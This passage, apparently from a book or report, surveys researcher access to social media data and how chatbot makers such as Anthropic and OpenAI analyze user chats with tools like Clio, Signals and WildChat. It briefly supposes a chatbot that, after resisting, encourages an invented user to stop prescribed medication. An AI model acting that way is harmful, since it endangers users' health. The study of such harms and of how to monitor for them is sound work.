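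The scandal also gave Facebook's lawyers a lasting reason to refuse researchers access to data. In 2019 the company agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over its handling of user data. It also agreed to run a privacy program under a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court can enforce.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily announced Social Science One, a replacement for open access. Facebook would supply data and charitable foundations would pay for the research. A committee of academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data existed and help choose the projects. Facebook would have no veto over what researchers published.

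The main data set covered web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It gave the number of people who viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age, gender and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook had expected to release it within months but took almost two years, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The delay was largely due to privacy concerns, because detailed counts can reveal what one person did. If a table shows that one man over 65 in a small country clicked a certain link, his neighbors may be able to guess who he is.

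Facebook's answer was differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published numbers so that they come out almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ only in one person's records, and let *M* be the random procedure that turns a data set into published results. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

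Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns very little about that person. For a count that one person can change by at most 1, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 1/ε. When ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. Facebook used a variant that had differently shaped noise and protected single actions, such as one person's click on one link.

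In this example, noise of 14 hardly matters if 400,000 people clicked a link, but if only 20 did, the published figure could easily be 5 or 35. Adding up small groups doesn't solve the problem, because the noise also accumulates. In a total over 10,000 groups, it has a standard deviation of about 1,400. Differential privacy therefore works much better for studying common behavior than rare behavior.

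Researchers can allow for the noise because they know its distribution. The 100-share threshold was harder to correct for because links below it were missing. Their absence made news, including fake news, appear to make up as much as four times the share of what people saw that it did in a representative sample.

The worst flaw in the data was accidental. In September 2021, Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had left out people who did not engage with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had used the data for about two years, often to study misinformation, and people who ignore politics may well differ from everyone else on that subject. Facebook apologized, blamed a technical error and, according to Engadget, told researchers that the figures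 for other countries were accurate.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered that users were missing from the research data when he compared it with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published that August (ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). The academics had no access to the underlying records, so they had little chance of noticing the error before Facebook published the report.

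### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, tried to avoid depending on Facebook for data by asking its users instead. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The researchers used these copies to study how political advertisers chose their audiences.

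In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of the NYU researchers and a lead engineer, which also cut them off from Facebook's research tools. According to Tech Newsday's *FTC Shuts Down Facebook's Claim For Stopping NYU Research*, Mike Clark, a product director at Facebook, said the project violated the company's terms of use and a privacy program under the FTC's order.

The FTC objected within days. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the decree allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that he hoped the company was not using privacy as "a pretext to advance other aims" (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). According to Verdict, Facebook conceded that the decree was not the reason for the ban but still said that the researchers had broken its privacy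 terms.

Facebook's remaining complaint was that the plug-in gathered information about people who had not installed it. This had been the problem with Kogan's app, so the company had reason to look closely. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the plug-in's code twice and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Bradbury's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. The researchers said that the people without the plug-in whose names it collected were advertisers.

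Levine's letter did not get the researchers' accounts back. He said settling disputes between Facebook and third parties was not the FTC's job. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to restore the accounts in *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers' Accounts*, but could not force it to. Privacy law allowed Facebook to make an exception for the researchers but did not require it to.

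### The 2020 election studies

A year before it closed the NYU accounts, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) began its largest collaboration with academics, on the effects of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The founders of Social Science One recommended two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the outside team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, seventeen academics took part and agreed with the company in advance that they could publish whatever they found.

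Academics and Meta employees designed the studies together and registered their plans before they saw the results. Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data, while the lead academics had the final say over the papers. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. Most of the experiments compared consenting users who were randomly assigned a changed version of the service with users whose service stayed the same.

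| What changed for some users | Main result |
|---|---|
| The feed showed posts in order of time instead of the algorithm's order | People spent less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content; political polarization did not detectably change |
| The Facebook feed left out posts that friends had reshared | People saw less political news and knew less about the news; their opinions did not detectably change |
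| The Facebook feed showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | Polarization did not detectably change |
| The feed showed about 70% less content from untrustworthy sources | Attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had seen a lot of such content |
| People deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election | Political participation fell, mainly online |

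The first papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, presented them as evidence that key features of the platforms do not on their own cause harmful polarization. Several of the researchers objected that he was overstating the findings, since an experiment lasting a few months can't show how a decade of social media affected a country. *Science* headlined its coverage "Wired to Split". According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, Meta asked the journal to add a question mark, and the journal refused.

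The project had appointed Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to watch the work and report on it publicly. He found the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but he also called them "independence by permission" and said the project was not a model for future collaborations. He explained this verdict in the Tech Policy Press interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics could not browse the raw data, so they depended on Meta's employees to tell them what it contained. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger agreed with both Wagner's praise and his criticism, and noted that Meta's press release used the word "independent" 18 times.

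### Emergency changes during an experiment

Researchers later disputed the comparison between the algorithm's feed and the chronological one. Andrew Guess and his colleagues, who ran the experiment from September 24 to December 23, 2020, reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed. But after the election on November 3, while false claims of voter fraud were spreading, Facebook temporarily changed the algorithm to show less news from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) reported that Facebook made 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes during the experiment. Guess and his colleagues had not reported any of them in their paper.

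Bagchi's team used the link data from Social Science One to measure the effect. The untrustworthy share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and applied throughout the experiment, the algorithm's advantage over the chronological feed would have been about 22% in normal times, roughly half the published figure. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. A surge of election misinformation may also have hidden some of the changes' effect.

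The experiment still gives a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it stood that autumn. It is much weaker evidence about the algorithm at other times, which is what most readers wanted to know about. Guess and his colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is reasonable, but readers could not learn from it that the system had changed during the study. Thorp and Vinson (2024) took up the criticism in a *Science* editorial, *Context matters in social media*. According to a Slashdot news summary, *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions.

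The press reported some of the changes at the time, so Facebook had not kept them entirely secret. Academics can be free to write what they like about an experiment while the company changes the product under study, so Meta's assurance in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full independence does not answer the objection. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi's team also noted that Facebook had not updated the link data since 2022, so researchers could not use it to run the same check on the 2024 election.

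### The end of free access to Twitter

For several years after 2018, Twitter gave researchers freer access to data than Facebook did. Michigan Public (2023) reported that in early 2023 academic institutions could still download tweets from Twitter's entire archive for free, and many other users could download two million recent tweets a month. Researchers wrote thousands of papers with this data, partly because so many politicians and journalists used the site.

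Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access. A basic plan then cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets. Researchers could previously get a 10% sample of all tweets, about a billion a month, at low cost. The most expensive new plan offered a fifth of that volume at about 400 times the price, according to Nieman Lab.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 affected researchers and learned of more than 100 projects that had been canceled, halted or moved to other platforms. One of the affected projects was Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimated which accounts were bots. Josephine Lukito, one of the survey's researchers, recalled in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that Musk had cited Botometer when he talked about the number of bots on Twitter.

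The company, now called X, has changed its prices several times since. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), it replaced its monthly plans of $200 and $5,000 with payment per use in 2026. As of November 2026, X capped pay-per-use accounts at 3 million posts a month and required an enterprise contract for more. That is probably enough to track every post by members of Congress, but it is about 0.3% of what the old 10% sample supplied.

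### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Researchers who cannot afford an API can scrape the website by using software to copy posts from its public pages. In February 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, estimated that ten previously banned accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had gathered their tweets with a scraping tool that used the site's search function. According to X, CCDH also borrowed another organization's login to Brandwatch, an analytics service with licensed Twitter data.

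X sued CCDH in July 2023. X's terms of service banned scraping without permission, and the company claimed it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars in revenue from advertisers who paused their spending after CCDH's reports. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in March 2024. He wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech."

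Breyer applied a California law that lets defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits over speech on public issues. In his full reasoning, reproduced on FindLaw, he treated scraping for a public report as newsgathering, which the law protects. X could then continue its case only by showing that it would probably win. For its contract claim, it had to show that the breach caused losses it could legally recover. But its losses came from advertisers who had read the reports, and X admitted that it would have had none of the losses it claimed if CCDH had scraped the tweets and then discarded them. X had chosen not to sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

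The ruling was narrower than CCDH's supporters said. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that the law protects anyone who scrapes public websites and publishes newsworthy information about the data. The judge did not rule on CCDH's argument that a ban on such scraping violates public policy, because X Corp.'s claim failed on damages. A company that could prove a direct loss from scraping, such as the cost of extra servers, might do better.

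X appealed, arguing that the case was about data security, MediaPost reported. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the appeal judges appeared skeptical of X's claims at a hearing in autumn 2026. They had not announced a decision by early December, more than three years after X sued. The lawsuit worried other researchers before any judge ruled on it. About half of respondents to the 2023 survey said they feared legal action over their own work on X.

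### CrowdTangle

Facebook owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting the most attention. In 2021, academics from NYU and Université Grenoble Alpes discovered that it was missing scores of posts from around the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The posts had been missing since at least May of that year, according to Politico's *Thousands of posts around January 6 riots go missing*. Facebook said it had removed them by accident and had fixed the error.

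Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was in some ways better, since it showed how many views a post had. But academics and nonprofit researchers had to apply for access and analyze the data in a secure environment, and most news organizations did not qualify.

### Public posts and private chats

Researchers call the period since 2018 the "post-API age." *The post-API age of social media data access*, a history of how access changed on six platforms, concludes that researchers always depend on company decisions, which shift with scandals, regulation and changes of leadership. Chatbot companies can withdraw access just as easily, including access through Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers. University ethics boards did not decide any of the disputes over Facebook and Twitter data.

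Scraping will not help much with chatbots. CCDH could collect tweets without X's help because anyone could see them, while a chat is visible only to the user and the company. A few users publish links to their conversations, but people rarely do that with the ones that matter most for safety. Even a final victory for CCDH would therefore give researchers almost no chat logs. (The EU's Digital Services Act takes another approach, by requiring the largest services to give approved researchers data.)

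The lack of public traces also makes a company's figures harder to check. Both Giglietto and Bagchi's team found a problem by comparing one set of Facebook's numbers with another. If a chatbot company reports that a certain share of its users show signs of psychosis, outsiders usually have nothing to compare that figure with. An honest mistake like the one that removed half of Facebook's US users from the data could go unnoticed for years.

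Researchers studying chatbots face a problem much like the one caused by the emergency changes of 2020, because companies often update their models and the hidden instructions that guide them. A researcher who sees harmful replies become rarer over six months needs to know what the company changed and when. Labelling each log with the model version helps only if the label also records changes to the instructions and safety filters.

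Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing chats than to sharing public posts, and differential privacy only partly addresses it. The method can protect a published count of harmful conversations, but someone must still read the conversations to produce that count. The noise it adds may also hide rare harms, especially when researchers break the count down by age or model version. Consent is simpler for chats. Kogan's app took data from users' friends without their consent, whereas a chat normally has only one human participant, who can agree to donate it. A smaller version of the problem remains because users write about other people.

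Outside researchers can also often pay to use a chatbot's underlying model through an API, which they could not do with Facebook's feed. They can then build their own chat service, recruit volunteers and randomly assign them different versions. Social media researchers have run a similar experiment without relying on the platform, using a browser extension to reorder what consenting users saw on X. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, welcomed that experiment because platforms rarely cooperate with such studies. Experiments with chatbots can test for dependence but are less useful for finding rare harms, because a laboratory can recruit perhaps a few thousand volunteers, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to be among them.

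## How companies analyze their users' chats

With personal data in aggregated or de-identified form, OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to "conduct research", and Anthropic's allows it to "conduct research, study user behavior, and train our AI models". In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found both passages when they compared what six American developers may do with their users' chats. Facebook's Data Use Policy, by contrast, did not contain the word "research" when the company ran its mood experiment in 2012.

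### What the terms permit

King's team at Stanford University collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and sorted the provisions by hand. They needed so many because the main privacy policies left out much of what the companies do with chats. For OpenAI, they read six documents, including four FAQ pages.

They concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on consumer chats by default. Amazon is the doubtful case because its written policies don't mention training. The team relied on a notice in the chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had agreed to it, but in August 2025 it announced that it would include everyone who did not opt out. Companies usually leave business customers' chats out of training unless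 those customers choose to share them.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) checked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2026. All five trained on consumer chats by default. On at least two, a user who had opted out could undo that choice for a whole conversation by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply.

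All five providers also reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini displays a warning about this in the chat window, telling users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google can keep reviewed chats for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user has refused to let it train on them and for up to five years otherwise, though users can delete them earlier. King and colleagues found that every developer they studied appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

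The five providers also share users' data with outside vendors for purposes such as safety auditing, and users typically can't find out which vendors can read their conversations. The providers promise not to sell the data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its Free and Go plans, and its privacy policy now lists ad personalization as a separate purpose for using data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

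Both studies are about documents, so they show what companies may do, not what they actually do. They also show that users have little control. The setting most companies offer is for training, and Christakis recommends separate controls for training, analytics and safety, which users don't currently have. Even if Marta, the invented user with bipolar disorder, switched off training, a safety filter could still flag her conversation about lithium for an employee to read.

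### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Anthropic built Clio to show its staff what users do with Claude without having them read the conversations. It is the best-documented tool for analyzing chats, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it in enough detail for outsiders to build a copy. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has let some outside researchers run studies with it since August 2026.

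A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations. The main published analysis used one million conversations on the Free and Pro plans from a week in October 2024. Clio can draw conversations at random, which gives short and long ones equal weight, or draw replies at random and keep the conversations they belong to, which favors long ones. Marta's three-week conversation would be much more likely to appear in the second kind of sample. Staff can also narrow a sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns an election.

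Next, Clio extracts "facets", which are answers to fixed questions about each conversation. Simple software can find some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small, cheap version of Claude reads the conversation and answers a question like "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns. For Marta's conversation, it might write that the user asked about stopping a mood medication because of side effects, leaving out her psychiatrist's surname and the clinic's town.

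Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It places *k* center points among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Marta's summary would probably end up near other complaints about side effects, even those that share few words with it. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because knowing them could help someone running many fake accounts keep their activity too small to form its own group.

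A larger model then writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each group. It compares 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside the group with the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that the description fits the first set but not the second. Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations. It also discards groups with too few separate accounts, because one person can have 200 conversations about the same illness. Finally, a model grades each remaining description for privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes descriptions that contain private information. A grade of 3 is acceptable and means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts. In 2024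 the whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Clio's results depend heavily on the facet question. If the question is what users ask for, Clio counts Marta's conversation as a request for advice about medication, and the analyst never learns that the model resisted for two weeks and then gave in. To find that pattern, someone has to think of asking whether the assistant encouraged a user to stop a prescribed treatment. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find "unknown unknowns", but it is better at finding unexpected topics than unexpected behavior by the model, which somebody has to suspect before they can ask about it.

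### How accurate and how private Clio is

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations without access to the topics, then assigned each group to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of about the same size, which covered 18 harmful topics such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures. The team attributed this partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing and discussing such material.

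Artificial conversations are an easy test, since Claude wrote each one to fit a topic and real users change the subject. But staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some of the subjects.

Clio is accurate enough to measure common uses, but small error rates become a serious problem for rare ones. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a certain harm, and a model flags all of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Someone would then have to read the flagged conversations to find the real cases, which Clio was designed to avoid. Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's output a starting point for investigation and say that it can't prove the absence of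 a behavior.

To test privacy, the team ran an automatic grader over a sample of 5,000 conversations at successive stages. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The grader, itself a model, had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 descriptions. But the team had made the failing examples by inserting invented private details into clean text, and real leaks may be harder to recognize.

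Clio offers no mathematical guarantee like differential privacy, because nobody has a simple way to add calibrated noise to a written description. It relies on several imperfect layers of protection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats to show that a hostile outsider could defeat all of the layers together. They doubt that better filtering alone would fix this. Anthropic has acknowledged the general risk and is exploring mitigations. In an outside audit it commissioned, testers could not identify any users.

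### Clio without its privacy limits

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who misuse Claude, and for this purpose it removes several of the protections.

| | Studies of general use | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Clio discards them | Clio keeps them |
| Privacy check on descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Approved analysts, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorized staff |

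The best example of Clio's value is the discovery of a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines. Each account asked Claude for keywords on the same subject, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio grouped the conversations together, staff investigated the accounts, and Anthropic banned them. Because the pattern was visible only across many accounts, a researcher who had collected chats from a few hundred volunteers would almost certainly have missed it.

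Anthropic has also run Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and used Clio to look for risks that its pre-release tests had missed. In the months before the US election that November, it searched political conversations and removed accounts that were using Claude for campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other safety tools. Tamkin and colleagues compared how concerning Claude rated each group of conversations with how often the company's automatic filters flagged it. The two scores agreed fairly well (correlation 0.71), and the team looked for problems where they differed. The filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details, as well as Dungeons & Dragons players discussing the combat strength of monsters.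 They had often missed sexually explicit text when users asked for a translation of it.

The Common Rule does not cover this kind of product work, whoever does it. Clio also protects privacy least here, because the results are traced back to accounts and authorized staff then read conversations. Only in the studies of general use does Clio spare users from human readers.

### *How People Use ChatGPT*

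According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, proposed a joint study of the company's internal data to the Harvard economist David Deming in spring 2025, while Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI's headquarters. They published the study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), that September. Deming was the only one of its seven authors without a post at OpenAI.

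The team drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. (OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of 1.5 million, perhaps because it included other samples.) Software first removed personal details from the text. A language model then classified users' messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, by topic, by whether they were probably for work, and by whether the user was asking for information, requesting a finished product or just expressing something. Unlike Clio, which forms its groups from the data, this method can find only what the researchers have defined in advance, but it can measure change because it applies the same categories every month.

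No one on the team read the messages, so the model's labels were hard to check. The team instead had people label messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users given free access to OpenAI's models, and compared those labels with the model's. But WildChat users are unusual. When Anthropic ran Clio on the collection, it found that a large share of them wanted help writing prompts for an image generator. A model that sorts their messages well might do worse on a long, confused message from someone in distress.

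For data on users' jobs and education, the team used a data clean room, a secure environment where researchers can run only queries approved in advance and receive only aggregate results. An outside vendor held the data, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. The team reported nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. The researchers could learn, for example, how people in management used ChatGPT, but could not look up an individual manager.

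The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% over the period. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% would be about 340 million a week, though some readers took the 1.9% figure to mean that few people confide in ChatGPT.

Chatterji and colleagues note in their acknowledgments that Harvard's IRB approved the study (IRB25-0983). If OpenAI had funded the study itself and used only its own staff, it could have published the same tables without this approval.

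Deming saw only results. Cornell had not reviewed the Facebook study because its researchers, too, had seen only results. Harvard may have reviewed Deming's study anyway because two of his co-authors worked for both Harvard and OpenAI, or it may have been more cautious after what happened to Cornell. The board's approval protected users less than the technical design did, since OpenAI held all the messages before the board was involved and kept them afterwards.

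### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication called Signals, which anyone may download and reuse. As of its October 2026 update, *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It gives the share of messages on each topic, broken down by features such as users' age group and whether the message was for work. It also ranks countries by use per person. It leaves out business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

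According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI produces the figures by sampling 100,000 messages each month, having a model classify them, and adding random noise for differential privacy with ε = 2. This protection is much weaker than in the earlier example, where ε was 0.1. One message can make a result up to about 7.4 times as likely, compared with about 1.1 times in that example, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee applies to each message separately, so it is weaker for a person who sends hundreds of them.

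In practice, most of the protection comes from the sampling. At the July 2025 rate, OpenAI would pick about one message in 780,000, so any particular message is almost certainly not in the data. OpenAI accounts for this when calculating how much noise to add. By its formulas, the noise in each monthly count has a standard deviation of only two or three messages, which hardly affects a worldwide figure based on 100,000 messages.

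Signals is therefore precise about common uses of ChatGPT, but it contains almost nothing about safety. A harm that occurs in one message in a million would appear in the sample about once every ten months. Even then, readers would not see it, because the published topics are as broad as "Practical Guidance" and "Self-expression". The categories also describe only what the user wanted. If Marta had used ChatGPT, Signals might have counted one of her messages as a request for health advice, but it would not have shown whether the advice was good.

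The sample also omits some of the people who matter most for safety. According to its early 2026 method page, OpenAI leaves out minors, users who have opted out of training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Each exclusion is reasonable, and some respect a choice the user made. But the sample may then miss conversations that users deleted because they were distressing, and misuse that led to bans. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, and King's team thought it likely that OpenAI trained on minors' chats by default. OpenAI may therefore train on teenagers' conversations but leave them out of its public statistics.

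### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published joint research on whether ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. It combined an analysis of chat logs under OpenAI's terms of service with an experiment under academic rules.

For the first part, OpenAI ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of emotional involvement, such as users seeking comfort or treating the chatbot as a friend. No person read the conversations. The company also surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

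For the second part, MIT researchers recruited 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. An IRB approved this part, and the participants gave informed consent.

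Compared with text, the voice versions seemed to help at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Across all nine combinations, people who spent more time with ChatGPT reported more loneliness and dependence and less contact with others.

Most people remember that last result best, but it is the least certain. The researchers assigned the version and the kind of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may simply use a chatbot more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant better or worse off.

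The logs covered millions of conversations but couldn't show how people felt after closing the app. The questionnaires measured those feelings, but in fewer than a thousand volunteers. The different ethical treatment of the study's two parts is easier to defend here than in the Facebook case, because the researchers changed the experience only of people who had agreed to take part. The users behind the 3 million conversations had agreed only to the terms of service, but the study changed nothing for them.

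### The case for letting companies do this

Companies have a good argument for analyzing chats without asking permission each time. When someone uses a thousand accounts to produce spam or fraud, the company has to find them within hours or days, and a committee that meets once a month is too slow. The same is true when a new model behaves badly. Asking for individual consent would make abuse even harder to catch, since the people who misuse a chatbot would refuse.

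This argument for speed applies to safety work, most of which would not need ethics review even if Congress extended the Common Rule to every company, because it is not research as the rule defines it. The argument does not justify avoiding outside review of the studies that companies publish as research. Review also isn't always slow. OpenAI and Deming went from a conversation in the spring to a finished paper in mid-September, including approval from Harvard's IRB. Most academics wait longer, but most also have to find the data first.

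A second argument is that a tool like Clio exposes users less than having someone read a sample of their conversations, which is how companies previously had to find out what people used their chatbots for. An analyst who sees only that several thousand people asked about the side effects of medication learns nothing about any one of them. If a university received the same conversations as raw text, more people would see more private details, even with an excellent ethics board. For questions about common behavior, the companies' method is better for users than the traditional academic one.

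Clio works less well for rare and serious harms because it leaves out groups below a minimum size, which may include the first few users with a new kind of problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A company can get around this by lowering the limits and reading individual conversations, as Anthropic does in safety investigations, but outsiders who receive only the published tables don't have that option.

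Companies also decide which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Anthropic's researchers wrote that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data private even when publishing it would serve the public. They published their own list of common uses, although they said this could hurt Anthropic commercially. Evidence that a chatbot had talked people out of taking their medication would be much harder for its maker to publish than a fairly harmless list of popular uses. OpenAI has released estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, but no American research rule required it to make those estimates or let anyone check them.

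## How outside researchers obtain chats without the companies

Researchers who cannot get a company's logs can run a free chatbot and record what people type, copy conversations that users have posted online, ask or pay users for their chat histories, or have a model play the user. All four methods miss many of the people and conversations that a company can see.

### Free chatbots that record their users

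The first large collections came from websites that offered a free chatbot in return for the logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two such services, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but before chatting they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm a second message. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. It used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, replaced each IP address with a code, and published the rest.

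Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from a similar site, which offered 25 models between April and August 2023. Its users consented by accepting the terms of use, much as a chatbot company's customers do, but these terms allowed the researchers to release the conversations.

Free chatbots attract unusual users. About 30% of WildChat's users were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, which people may be more willing to request anonymously. On the LMSYS site, almost half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that few people use today, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. Some messages followed the same template so closely that Zheng's team suspected scripts had submitted them.

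Researchers can still use the logs to track how a model's behavior changes. WildChat's chatbots gave toxic replies far more often in April and May 2023 than later that year, and Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to an update that OpenAI made on June 27. They could see the drop without OpenAI's help because they had recorded the date and model of each conversation.

Harms that build up over weeks are much harder to find this way. WildChat conversations averaged two and a half exchanges, and only 3.7% of them had more than ten. Because users had no accounts, researchers can recognize a returning user mainly by the coded IP address. That address may change from day to day, and several people may share it. If Marta had told a WildChat service about her lithium over three weeks, her messages could easily look like those of several strangers.

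Free chatbots also cost their hosts money. Zhao's team had to suspend its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons.

The team kept collecting, and a later version of WildChat has about 4.7 million conversations, but its quality is doubtful. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used WildChat because its main data, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, could not be released. The paper found huge spikes in WildChat's daily traffic late in the period. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 coded addresses, an average of more than 200 each. The remaining addresses averaged fewer than two, so many of the removed conversations were probably automated.

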